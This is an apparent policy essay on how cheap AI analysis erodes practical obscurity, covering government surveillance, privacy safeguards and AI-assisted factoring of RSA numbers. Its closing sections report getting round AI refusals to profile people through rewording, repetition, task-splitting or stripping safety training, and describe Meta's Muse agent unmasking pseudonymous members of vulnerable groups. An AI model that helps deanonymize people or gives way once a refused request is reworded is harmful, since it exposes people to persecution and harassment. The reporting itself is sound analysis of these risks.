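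The Flaw's *Surveillance Technologies* reports that Flock Safety scans 20 billion vehicles a month, stores the results in a searchable national database, and sends alerts to officers within seconds. An error in one of its alerts led to the arrest of a man named Upchurch, who received a $35,000 settlement from the arresting officer. As with face searches, even a low error rate would produce many errors. If the system misread one plate in 100,000, a hypothetical rate, it would misread 200,000 plates a month. Nearly all of these errors would be harmless, because a misread plate leads to a stop only if it matches a wanted one, and an officer who compares the alert with the actual plate can catch the error.

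### Deployments in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025, *Axios* reported that the US State Department was using AI to search the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for apparent support of Hamas or other banned groups. The software flags visa holders, and officials decide whether to cancel their visas. That August, the department said it was continually vetting all 55 million people with US visas. A single ten-minute check on each person would take about 4,600 full-time staff a year to complete. If the department's claim is literally true, software must do most of the first pass.

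Testimony at a trial that summer showed that people still did much of the later work. Peter Hatch, an official at the Department of Homeland Security, testified that his office had looked into more than 5,000 people, mostly from the website Canary Mission, which lists people it accuses of hating Israel. The office wrote reports on 100 to 200 of them and had to move analysts from other duties to do so. In September 2025 the judge ruled that the government's policy of targeting foreign academics for their political speech violated the First Amendment.

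Human review did not prevent bad decisions. Rumeysa Öztürk, a doctoral student at Tufts University, spent six weeks in detention after co-writing a student newspaper article about Gaza. According to the *Washington Post*, a State Department memo written before her arrest found no evidence that she had supported terrorism or engaged in antisemitic activity. A more accurate model would not have helped her, because the officials had correct information and acted anyway.

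In another check, done without AI in spring 2025, a team of 10 to 20 officials ran the names of 1.3 million foreign students through an FBI database of criminal records and got about 6,400 matches. The government then ended thousands of students' registrations, which put their right to stay in doubt. Some of these students had only a traffic offence or a dismissed charge. After more than 100 lawsuits, the government restored the registrations. The search had found real entries in most cases, but a team that small could not have looked properly into what each entry meant.

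The immigration enforcement agency, ICE, uses a tool called ELITE, made by the software company Palantir. 404 Media reported in January 2026 that ELITE takes in addresses from several sources, including the federal health department, and shows possible targets on a map. Each target has a dossier and a score for how likely the person is to live at the address. Officers choose where to go. Even if a high score is right about the address, it does not show who else will be at home or whether the immigration record behind the entry is up to date.

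This work still requires staff. *Wired* reported in October 2025 that ICE planned to hire nearly 30 contractors to search social media around the clock, allowing 30 minutes for the most urgent cases. Police also use software to work out where photographs were taken and to search for faces, and errors have sent innocent people to jail.

### Data the government buys

*Carpenter* and *Chatrie* concern data that the government forced a company to hand over. Agencies can also buy data from brokers, who collect it from phone apps and advertising networks. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for such purchases. FBI Director Kash Patel confirmed to senators in March 2026 that the bureau buys commercially available information.

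The argument for letting the FBI buy these records is that a hedge fund or a foreign government can buy them too, so forbidding only the FBI would be strange. The argument against is that the government could then buy what the Constitution forbids it to demand. In a report released in 2023, an advisory panel to the director of national intelligence observed that the government would never have been permitted to make billions of people carry tracking devices, yet it can now buy the equivalent.

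The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The House of Representatives passed it 219 to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate did not vote on it. Members of both parties introduced the Government Surveillance Reform Act, which includes a similar requirement, in March 2026. Montana became the first state to adopt its own rule in 2025. These measures restrict the data agencies can obtain, but they would do little to stop agencies from using a model to read what people have posted in public.

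### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2025 Anthropic agreed to supply its Claude models to the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) under a contract worth up to $200 million. The company's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the department demanded that Anthropic allow the models to be used for "all lawful purposes" instead.

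Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a statement on February 26. He supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, but argued that some domestic mass surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. As an example, he said the government can buy records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and a powerful model can automatically combine these scattered, harmless pieces into a picture of anyone's life, on a huge scale.

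Sean Parnell, the department's spokesman, wrote that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal. He added that it would not let any company dictate how it made operational decisions.

The two statements conflict less than they seem to. If "surveillance" means only what the law already forbids, the department gave up nothing by disclaiming it. Amodei was worried about analysis that the law allows, which an "all lawful purposes" clause would permit. The department's stronger argument is that the government should decide which uses to allow, because voters can remove a government but not a software supplier. An agency that depends on a model also has reason to fear that the supplier will withdraw it during an operation. But a company is normally free to decline a contract, and Congress had not settled the question in dispute.

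On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case.

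OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on the day of Trump's order. After criticism, the company announced added wording that barred deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through commercially acquired personal data. The new wording covers Amodei's example, although much depends on how the department interprets "deliberate".

### Rules that assume most breaches go unnoticed

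Limited staff also protects people who break minor rules. Almost every driver speeds at times, and most are never fined. Legislators know this and may set higher fines to compensate. In the economist Gary Becker's model of crime, the expected penalty deters people, and it equals the chance of being caught times the fine. Suppose a legislature wants an average penalty of $50 per offence and expects the police to catch one offender in 20. It sets the fine at $1,000. If cameras then catch every offender and the fine stays the same, the average penalty rises to $1,000 without a vote to make the law harsher.

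Full enforcement would make some rules absurd. In 2007, the law professor John Tehranian calculated that an imaginary colleague could face $12.45 million in copyright damages for an ordinary day of forwarding emails, doodling and singing in public. Exact enforcement also requires decisions that officers make without noticing. In an experiment that Woodrow Hartzog helped to run, 52 programmers wrote software to issue speeding tickets using data from one car's commute, which lasted about an hour. Some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every sensor reading above the limit.

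Australia automated a welfare check that had been limited by staff time, but left the rules unchanged. Its welfare agency used to follow up about 20,000 discrepancies a year between benefit claims and tax records. Under the automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, it handled about 20,000 a week. The scheme assumed that people had earned their annual income evenly across the year, which is wrong for anyone with irregular work. Staff had previously caught such mistakes by checking each person's actual earnings. In 2020 the government agreed to refund about 470,000 debts.

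Cheap detection may be worse when the law is enforced selectively than when it is enforced fully. Robert Jackson, then the US attorney general, warned in 1940 that when the law contains enough offences, a prosecutor can choose a person first and then look for a crime. Searching someone's whole life for a breach used to take a team of investigators. If the search costs no more than a dossier, which cost about $100 in the study by Paleka and colleagues, an official can order one for every critic on a list.

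### The case for cheaper investigation

The shortage of staff also harms victims of crime. American police solve only a little over half of murders and roughly one property crime in seven. In 2023 the US clearinghouse for child sexual exploitation received more than 36 million reports, and Stanford researchers found that investigators struggled to tell which ones concerned a child in immediate danger. A model that sorted these reports well would expose few innocent people to new scrutiny, since the police already have the reports. Chatrie's case had gone cold until police got three names from Google's data, though the Supreme Court noted some uncertainty about how often geofence warrants work.

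Enforcement limited by staff time can also be unfair, because officials with little time tend to choose the cases that are easiest to pursue. A 2023 study by Stanford and US Treasury researchers found that the Internal Revenue Service audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, largely because of how it chose which claimants of certain low-income tax credits to audit. Auditing a business owner takes far more skilled work than querying such a claim by post. If complicated returns took little staff time to check, the agency would have less reason to concentrate on poor people.

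More certain detection could also allow milder punishment, since criminologists generally find that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the severity of the sentence. The policy writer Charles Fain Lehman has argued that widespread cameras would eventually bring fewer people into the criminal justice system. A reply from the Cato Institute (2026) points out that the same reasoning would justify a camera aimed at Lehman's own front door, which would record his deliveries, his dog walks and the times his children leave for school.

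The benefits are greatest when the police are trying to find out who committed a crime, and the risks come mainly from searches that start with the whole population. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2023), in *Search and Seizure Budgets*, propose capping the number of searches and seizures that the police may carry out in a given period. A force could then use the cheapest tools but would still have to decide which cases justified a search, as it did when each search took a team of officers.

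## Safeguards that hold when analysis is cheap

A cap on searches works only if the police obey it. Other safeguards change the data or prevent access to it, so an analyst with unlimited time learns little more than one with an hour.

### Not collecting and deleting

In 2016 a federal grand jury in Virginia demanded the data that the makers of Signal, an encrypted messaging app, held on two phone numbers. Only one of the numbers had an account. The company could supply only the dates on which the user had opened the account and last connected, because it stored almost nothing else, and no model can infer a person's social life from those two dates.

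Engineers call this practice data minimization. Google also did this when it moved users' location histories from its servers to their phones, so it no longer has a central file to search for everyone who was near a bank. The police can still examine a suspect's phone, but only after they have identified the suspect.

Minimization limits only the data held by the organisation that practises it. A phone company still records which masts a Signal user's phone connects to, and relatives still post photographs of the user.

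Deleting data later gives the same protection if nobody has copied it in the meantime. Suppose a post has a 5% chance of being copied each month. Deleting it after one month gives a 95% chance that no copy exists, but after five years that chance is under 5%. A setting that automatically deletes messages after a few weeks therefore protects people much better than deleting old ones just before applying for a job. Volunteers have circulated bulk archives of Reddit for years, and deleting a comment on the site does not remove it from those files. A legal duty to delete also can't be enforced on copies that nobody can trace.

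Training a language model is also a kind of copying. Retraining the model without a person's writing would remove that writing's influence, but this is expensive, so researchers have tried to make finished models "unlearn" particular material. In 2024 Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that models treated with some of these methods still retained, on average, 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. The figure rose to 83% when the researchers compressed the models by storing their numbers less precisely, a routine way to save memory, so the unlearning had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

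### Differential privacy

Organisations that need data about people often publish only statistics, but exact statistics can reveal individuals. Suppose a street has three residents, two women and a man. One table gives the residents' average age as 40, and another gives the women's as 30. The three ages add up to 120 and the women's ages add up to 60, so the man must be 60. A computer can do millions of such calculations at once.

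Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits what anyone can learn in this way by adding randomness to the results. Take any two datasets, A and B, that are identical except for one person's data. A method M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

P(M(A) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(B) ∈ S)

Adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε (epsilon) tightens this limit and so gives stronger protection.

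A survey technique from 1965 shows how this works. A pollster asks employees whether they have used illegal drugs. Each employee secretly tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is. On average, half of those who toss again happen to give the true answer, so three in four answers overall are true.

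A drug user says "yes" with probability 3/4 and anyone else with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain employee uses drugs, which is odds of 1 to 9. A "yes" can at most triple those odds to 3 to 9, which is a 25% chance. A faster computer or a second dataset doesn't loosen this limit on what the answer reveals, because the coin made the answer partly random. With ε = 0.1 the manager's estimate could rise only to about 11%, and with ε = 10 it could reach 99.96%.

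The pollster can still estimate how many employees used drugs. If 30% of 10,000 employees say "yes", she subtracts the 25% expected if nobody used drugs and doubles the remainder, which gives 10%. This estimate is less accurate, with a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points, compared with 0.6 if everyone had told the truth. With 100 employees, the margin would be 18 points, and the survey would be useless.

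Repeated questions weaken the protection. If the manager asked the same employee ten times, with new coin tosses each time, ten "yes" answers would multiply the odds by 3^10, or 59,049, and turn a 10% suspicion into near certainty. A publisher therefore has to set a total ε, often called a privacy budget, and divide it among all the results.

An office that already holds the true answers can publish a more accurate count by adding noise only to the total. One person changes a count by at most 1, so with ε = ln 3 an average error of about one person is enough, however large the population. An error of that size can matter a good deal in a count for a street of ten, though it hardly affects one for a town of 20,000.

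### The census dispute

The US Census Bureau used this second approach for the 2020 census because it had lost confidence in its older methods. In *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why* (2023), John Abowd, the bureau's former chief scientist, and colleagues worked backwards from 34 published tables, as in the example of the three residents. They reconstructed the age group, sex, race and ethnicity of all 97 million people in 70% of census blocks, the smallest areas for which the bureau publishes figures. The demographer Steven Ruggles and others had argued that most of the matches in earlier versions of this test would have occurred by chance. The 2023 paper answers that objection for 3.4 million people who differed from most of their neighbours, because Abowd and his colleagues inferred their race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy, far better than guessing.

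The bureau left state populations exact, since they determine each state's seats in Congress, but added noise to the counts for smaller places. Some results looked absurd, such as blocks inhabited only by children. Town officials and researchers complained about the errors, and Alabama sued in 2021 without success.

The guarantee was also weaker than the word "privacy" suggests. The redistricting tables about people had a total ε of 17.14. In theory, someone who combined every table could multiply the odds of a suspicion by e^17.14, or about 28 million, which would turn a one-in-a-million suspicion into 97% confidence. The realistic risk is much smaller because each table used only part of that total. The bureau chose this weak formal limit to keep the tables accurate, but many users still found them too inaccurate.

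The Census Project's *June 2026 Census Project Update* (2026) reports that the Department of Commerce issued an order on June 4, 2026, restricting the methods its statistical agencies may use. The order forbids all added noise in new products, including swapping records between places and generating synthetic ones, according to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026). The bureau may make figures coarser or, as a last resort, withhold them. Supporters of the change had called the noise a fraud on the public. Benjamin Osborne of the Center for Renewing America, a policy group, wrote that the government had replaced real communities with "statistical fiction", as quoted in Columbia Gorge News.

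Osborne has a point about small places, where the noise could noticeably change a count, but the order replaces small errors with missing figures. The bureau expects to publish less detail about small areas and population groups, and Talking Points Memo's *Right-Wing Groups Just Got a Big Win on the Census* reports that disadvantaged groups will probably become less visible as a result. Abowd and colleagues had tested alternatives and found that withholding figures gave partial protection against reconstruction but made the data useless for drawing electoral districts. Coarsening and withholding also lack a limit like ε that holds whatever else an attacker knows.

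Differential privacy limits what outsiders can learn from a published table by adding noise to it, but the office that publishes the table keeps the original data. A future government could therefore undo the protection without any analysis. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Data Privacy Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) describes a proposal by Russell Vought, the White House budget director, to republish the 2020 census results without the noise.

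### Why it cannot hide a post

Differential privacy suits statistics because a good statistic hardly depends on any one person's data. It would make a forum post useless to readers. To hide the author's contribution, the website would have to publish roughly the same text whether or not she had written anything, so nobody could read what she said.

It also permits conclusions about a person that could be drawn without that person's data. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, an insurer can raise a smoker's premium whether or not the smoker took part.

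Developers can train language models with differential privacy, which would reduce how much a model memorizes about an author. Google did this with VaultGemma, a small model it released in September 2025 with an ε of 2. It performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. Its privacy guarantee applies to each passage of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) rather than to each person, so it would be much weaker for someone who had written thousands of posts.

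### Letting researchers ask without taking the data away

Medical researchers often need details that a noisy table can't supply. One solution is to keep the records where they are and let researchers run queries on them.

OpenSAFELY works this way with patient records from English general practices. A team led by the Oxford doctor Ben Goldacre and colleagues in London set it up in 2020. A researcher writes an analysis program and tests it on made-up patient records. The platform then runs the program inside the data centres of the companies that store the real records. Trained staff check the tables before the researcher receives them, typically removing counts of seven or fewer and rounding the rest to the nearest five. The researcher never sees a real patient's record, and the platform publishes a log of the programs it runs.

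The platform's first major study appeared in *Nature* within months. It covered 17 million adults, of whom 10,926 had died with Covid-19, and measured how age, sex, poverty and existing illnesses affected the risk. The platform has since grown to cover the records of more than 50 million people, so the method supports research on a scale that few downloadable datasets have matched.

Rounded tables can still reveal private information. Suppose a researcher counts the HIV patients in a group, then repeats the count with one man left out, and each result is rounded to the nearest five. If the true counts are 12 and 11, both become 10 and the researcher learns nothing. If they are 13 and 12, they become 15 and 10, and the researcher learns that the man has HIV. The defence is a public log that names the project responsible, where two nearly identical programs stand out. By contrast, an attacker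 who has downloaded a dataset can try a million combinations without anyone noticing.

An AI agent could write a thousand such programs in an afternoon, but it could not make the staff check them any faster. The checking therefore still limits how quickly anyone can get results, including honest researchers. It would be harder to apply to free text, which OpenSAFELY leaves out. Checkers can see that a count is too small, but they may not notice that an unusual accident mentioned in a paragraph could identify a patient. People without an approved project, including most journalists, have no access.

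### What synthetic data leaks

A hospital that wants to release downloadable data can train a program on its patient records and publish the synthetic records the program generates. If 8% of the real patients over 60 have diabetes, about 8% of the synthetic patients over 60 should too. No row describes a real person, so there seems to be nobody to re-identify.

But the program was trained on real people's records, and its output can reveal that an unusual person was among them. Suppose a hospital treated one 97-year-old woman with haemophilia. If several synthetic patients are in their late nineties and have haemophilia, she was probably in the data. An attacker can test this systematically by training similar programs with and without her record and checking which output is more like the published data. If a dataset covers only patients at an HIV clinic, knowing that someone is in it reveals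 their diagnosis.

Theresa Stadler, Bristena Oprisanu and Carmela Troncoso ran attacks of this kind in *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day* (2022). They found that synthetic data either failed to protect some of the people in the original data or lost much of its usefulness, and that nobody could predict who would be exposed. Companies often check that synthetic data is private by measuring how far each synthetic record is from the nearest real one. *The DCR Delusion* (2025), by Zexi Yao and colleagues, showed that datasets can pass this test and still reveal who was in the original data.

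A generator of synthetic records trained with differential privacy carries a privacy guarantee that holds against any attack invented later. To provide it, the generator has to obscure the details of rare patients, which makes its output a poor source for studying rare diseases. Synthetic records are most useful where accuracy matters little, as when OpenSAFELY's researchers test their programs on made-up patients.

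### Encryption and its margin

Encryption also relies on analysis taking a lot of work, but it has a safety margin that practical obscurity lacks. Anyone who intercepts an encrypted message could in principle try every key. A common key length, 128 bits, allows about 3.4 × 10^38 keys, and a billion machines that each tried a billion keys a second would need almost 11 trillion years to try them all. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work and adds almost none for the user.

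RSA, which has protected much of the internet, relies on a different problem, factoring large numbers. Its public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is easy, but working back from the product gets very hard when it has hundreds of digits. In 1991 the company behind RSA began publishing challenge numbers so everyone could see how large a number people could factor.

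*RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier, 2020) reports that the factoring record reached 829 bits in 2020, with a calculation that would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years. On September 3, 2026, Eric Lu of the software company Cognition factored RSA-260, which has 862 bits. Scientific American initially reported that Lu had apparently used no AI, but *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (kjfriedo) credits both graphics processors (GPUs) and AI agents. Lu put the computing at 13.5 GPU-years, worth about $400,000 at market prices. On September 19, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor an 896-bit number, which he gives in full in *RSA-896*. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that this factorization took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. At Lu's prices, that would cost about $890,000.

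The agents adapted existing factoring programs to run on GPUs, engineering work that previously took scarce specialists, but discovered no new mathematics. The tracking site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimated on December 1 that a 2,048-bit key, the usual size today, is about 35 billion times harder to factor than the new record. At the same prices, factoring one key would cost about $31 quadrillion, more than 200 times the world's annual economic output. Old 1,024-bit keys are much closer to being breakable. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in November that agents working with cryptographers had found two ways to lower the cost further.

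These estimates assume that attackers use known methods. A mathematical discovery can remove a safety margin that faster computers would take decades to overcome. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, and they did not disclose the methods or name the affected systems. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another common method, is affected. The December 1 estimate for a 2,048-bit key may therefore be far too high, and outsiders can't tell by how much.

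Cryptographers expected quantum computers to break RSA eventually, so they had replacements ready. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses do not affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to them in the first half of 2027, several years early. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that an executive order had already brought the deadline for federal agencies forward from 2035 to 2030.

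Researchers are attacking the replacements too. That same week Anthropic published separate results that weakened the mathematics behind two of the new standards. The results don't allow a practical break, but the company said it was "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. In July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described a serious attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme that no production system used. The testing is meant to find such faults before people depend on a scheme.

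A new encryption key protects only the messages encrypted with it. Tsai quotes a National Security Agency warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. If they break the old scheme in 2035, they can read what they recorded in 2026. Similarly, a dataset without names may become identifiable when a new source of data appears.

### What each safeguard covers

| Safeguard | Covers | Leaves exposed |
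|---|---|---|
| Not collecting | Location histories, search logs and other records a company would otherwise hold, including from the police | Court files, public posts, photographs taken by others |
| Deletion | Old posts and pseudonymous accounts that nobody has copied | Archived posts, released datasets, what trained models remember |
| Differential privacy | People counted in published statistics | Individual posts, writing style, faces and places in photographs |
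| Controlled access | Detailed health and movement records that researchers need | Records already released, and misuse by whoever hosts the data |
| Synthetic data | People with common characteristics | Unusual people, unless the generator is differentially private |
| Encryption | Private messages and stored files | Anything public, hacked devices, and recorded messages if the scheme later fails |

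Whoever holds the data controls most of these safeguards. A patient cannot move her records into a system like OpenSAFELY, and a citizen cannot choose the census bureau's ε. A pseudonymous writer can encrypt her private messages and delete old posts, but none of the six safeguards protects a post while it is public, because anyone who can read it can also give it to a model.

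## Making analysis costly again

A public post has to stay readable, but websites, writers and AI companies can still make it more expensive to collect or analyse. Some obstacles add a cost for every target and others add one only once, so they deter different people. Suppose a website's limits add $8 to each investigation. A data broker with a million targets would spend another $8 million, but a man curious about one neighbour would hardly mind. If AI assistants instead refuse such requests, and getting round the refusal takes $1,000 of a programmer's time, the broker's costs rise by a tenth of a cent per target, while the curious man will probably give up.

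### Limits on reading and copying

A login wall makes visitors open an account, which lets the website count what each one reads. A rate limit caps how much an account can read in a given time. Scraping detection flags behaviour that would be odd in a human reader, such as opening 10,000 profiles in alphabetical order. Websites can also restrict their APIs, the interfaces through which programs request data in bulk. Lermen and colleagues suggest that such measures may reduce the harm from deanonymization, but did not test them.

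WhatsApp tells users which phone numbers have accounts, and in 2025 researchers at the University of Vienna showed that it did not effectively limit these lookups. They checked more than 100 million numbers an hour and found 3.5 billion accounts, more than half of them with a public profile photo. WhatsApp then tightened its limits. Under a hypothetical limit of 10,000 numbers a day per account, matching the researchers' pace would take 240,000 accounts.

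Charging for data adds little to the cost of analyzing one person's posts. In 2023 Reddit set a price of 24 cents per 1,000 API requests for large users. One request returns up to 100 posts, so fetching the 857 posts and comments that the average user in Du and colleagues' sample had written would take about nine requests. Those would cost about a fifth of a cent, compared with $1 to $4 per person for the agent that Lermen and colleagues tested. But the same price led Christian Selig to shut down Apollo, his popular app for reading Reddit, because he expected a bill of about $20 million a year.

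Twitter tried a much stricter limit in July 2023, when it temporarily restricted most accounts to reading 600 posts a day and blamed scraping. Suppose a scraper wants the histories of a million people with 857 posts each. Under that limit, the scraper would need about 48,000 accounts to finish in a month. Cambridge researchers reported in 2025 that passing the phone check for a fake account cost about 26 cents in the United States, so the accounts would cost $12,000, or just over a cent per target. If the website closed every fake account after a day, the scraper would need 1.4 million of them, and the cost would rise to 37 cents per target. A rate limit therefore does little unless the website also detects fake accounts well.

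Ordinary Twitter readers reached the limit within hours, and the company raised it to 1,000 posts the same day. Researchers lost more when Twitter ended free access to its API earlier that year. The 167 researchers surveyed by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research reported 30 cancelled projects and 47 stalled ones.

In August 2025 Reddit said it would stop the Internet Archive from saving most of its pages, because AI companies had been collecting Reddit posts from the archive. The block makes it harder for historians and journalists to find out what somebody wrote, but it also makes deleting a post more effective. It doesn't affect bulk copies of older Reddit posts already in circulation.

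Some websites demand computing work instead of money. Anubis, a free program released in January 2025, makes a visitor's browser solve a puzzle that takes about 65,000 attempts on average. When the software project GNOME installed it, only 3% of 81,000 requests got through over two and a half hours, which GNOME took as a sign that nearly all its traffic came from bots. But in August 2025 the security researcher Tavis Ormandy calculated that a scraper would need only about six minutes of computing to get into all 11,508 websites then using Anubis. The same month Codeberg, which hosts software projects, reported that AI scrapers had learned to solve the puzzles. Some people with slow phones had waited a minute or more for a page.

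### Rewriting text before posting it

Writers can also make their own posts less informative. Staab and colleagues, who had shown how much GPT-4 could infer from Reddit comments, used that ability as a defence in *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (2024). One model infers what it can about the author, such as age or location, and marks the passages that reveal it. A second model rewrites those passages, and the first then analyses the new version. For the beekeeping pharmacist, the first round might change "the hospital pharmacy" to "work", and the second might remove a regional word for a bread roll.

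Three rounds lowered the accuracy of the inferences from 66.3% to 45.3%. The chance of identifying someone can fall by a larger proportion, because an investigator usually needs several facts to do it. If the investigator needs four and the inferences are independent, the chance of getting all four right falls from 19% to 4%.

The protection weakens as posts accumulate. If each rewritten post has a 2% chance of revealing the author's town, there is an 87% chance that at least one of a hundred posts will reveal it. A rewriting tool that processes one post at a time can also miss facts that identify someone only in combination. And rewriting new posts does not change the old ones, which may already be enough to identify the account's owner.

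Rewriting also helps less when the topic reveals who wrote the text. For this reason, disguising the style protected reviewers much better than paper authors in tests by Desai and colleagues.

In a study by Staab and colleagues, fifty people generally preferred the rewritten texts to versions from a commercial redaction tool, which leaves gaps. Doing better than that tool is a low standard for someone who cares how they write. Rewriting a blogger's posts to hide her identity would remove the jokes and odd punctuation her readers enjoy, because stylometry measures those too. Someone asking about a rare disease can't leave out its name and still get useful advice.

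Using a commercial assistant to rewrite text also means showing the original to the company that runs it. To avoid this, Kyuyoung Kim and colleagues trained a model in 2025 that was small enough to run on a good home computer and whose rewrites protected privacy about as well as GPT-4's. Rewriting then costs almost nothing, but the writer still has to remember to do it every time and check that the result says what they meant.

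### Altering photographs

Fawkes, a program released by University of Chicago researchers in 2020, alters a portrait in ways that people hardly notice but that shift its embedding towards another person's. If a face-search company collects only altered pictures of a woman, the embedding it stores for her is wrong, and an ordinary photograph of her taken in the street should not match. In the researchers' tests, Fawkes defeated the face-recognition services that Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese company Face++ offered at the time. People downloaded it more than 500,000 times.

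Evani Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2022) that this protection does not last. They tested Fawkes and a similar program, LowKey, and showed that newer face-recognition models could match many of the altered pictures. A company could also download the programs and train its own model to ignore the changes. A user alters a picture once, before posting it, but a company that fails to recognise the woman this year can keep the picture and try again with next year's model. One unaltered picture from a friend's wedding may also be enough to find her.

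Similar changes can mislead models that guess where a photograph was taken. ReasonBreak, a 2025 system, targets models that reason from one clue to the next. In tests on seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, it protected only about a third of photographs at the neighbourhood level, though the best earlier method protected about a fifth. The developers had no access to the inner workings of the commercial models, so changes worked out on one model partly carry over to others. But nothing suggests the changes will last longer than Fawkes did.

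Changes to a picture that people can't see block analysis only as long as models process pictures differently from people. If a person can read a street sign, a good enough model should eventually be able to read it too. Cropping out the sign or covering a face with a solid block removes the information permanently, but part of the picture is lost.

### What AI companies refuse and what they can detect

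Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude sometimes refuse to investigate people. *Consent-Based LLM-OSINT for Person Profile Compilation*, by Lin, Pi and colleagues, examines how much these refusals prevent. (OSINT, or open-source intelligence, is research using public sources.) In February 2026, the researchers asked commercial assistants to compile profiles of people who had agreed to it, and told the assistants about the consent. ChatGPT's research tool and Claude often refused, but the paper gives no counts.

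Lin and colleagues also built their own program using open-weight Qwen models, which anyone can download and run. Given only the names of ten volunteers, it produced profiles in which 81% of the claims were correct, and it found 73% of the facts the researchers had established. A human analyst scored 95% and 93%. The volunteers mostly had academic or professional web pages, which made them easier to research than most people. The program also made false claims far more often than the dossier agent that Paleka and colleagues built, so its user had more to check.

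The refusals therefore left profiling possible but increased the work it took, from typing one sentence to building and correcting a complicated program. If somebody publishes the program, everyone else can use it with almost no effort. The refusals also stopped people who had permission. An assistant can't verify a claim of consent, so it has to either turn away honest users or accept the same claim from a stalker.

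A more basic difficulty is recognising a deanonymization request. As Lermen and colleagues point out, their method splits the task into summarising, searching and ranking, each of which looks harmless on its own. A forum moderator may want a summary of someone's posts, and a recruiter may want a ranking of which candidates best fit a description. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about companies' ability to block such misuse. Their agent named 11 of the interviewed scientists even though the researchers had not disguised the task.

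However, a company doesn't have to block every step. In the LinkedIn experiment, most of the correct matches at 99% precision depended on a model reading the shortlist. If companies could recognise and block that step when it involved private individuals, an investigator would have to do it with an open model or by hand. But it is also the step that most resembles a recruiter's work.

Usage policies forbid some of this. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 prohibited compiling profiles of people's private or sensitive information without their permission, and Anthropic's of September 2025 prohibited gathering private information, such as unpublished contact details, without permission. These rules clearly cover a leaked medical record. They are less suited to protecting practical obscurity, because each fact in a dossier may be public and only the act of collecting them intrusive. A user who reads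 "private" in its everyday sense might not realise that the policies could apply to such a dossier.

Account monitoring can catch misuse that isn't apparent from any single request, because the company sees a series of requests together. In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers who had used Claude against about 30 organisations by breaking their attacks into innocent-looking tasks. Claude had carried out the individual tasks, but Anthropic identified the hackers' activity from the overall pattern and banned their accounts. Someone deanonymizing thousands of forum users might leave a similar pattern. Monitoring could miss a man who makes only a dozen requests to find his former wife, or an investigator who divides the steps among several companies. It also requires the company to analyse its customers' conversations, many of which are private.

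Neither refusals nor monitoring can control a model that someone runs on their own computer. In 2023 researchers removed most of the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Open models still tend to be weaker, so investigators who rely on them tend to miss more answers and get more wrong. But in Anthropic's photograph test, the gap between the open model Kimi K3 and the best closed model was too small to protect many people, and the next open model may close it.

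### Meta's Muse assistant

In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, an AI agent that can send emails, book trips and buy things for its user. Soon afterwards, an investigation by the American news outlet Hunterbrook led to reports that Muse could also link people's accounts. According to Antipov, Hunterbrook's journalists spent two days asking Muse for members of groups including undocumented immigrants, transgender teachers, Iranian dissidents and women who had written about ordering abortion pills in states that ban them. Each request produced between 10 and 100 accounts.

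Muse searched posts, comments, profile descriptions and past usernames on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and sometimes added a full name or employer from the web. It connected several pseudonymous accounts to one owner. It also named a person whose identity news organisations had withheld for fear of persecution. It sometimes refused because of the risk of profiling or harassment, but slightly rewording the request could get an answer, and in several tests repeating it was enough.

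Antipov does not say how many of the identifications the journalists confirmed, or how many requests Muse refused. Hunterbrook's affiliated investment fund can trade on its findings, so Hunterbrook may benefit from dramatic ones. The test is still good evidence that the safeguard is unreliable, because a few failures are enough to show that.

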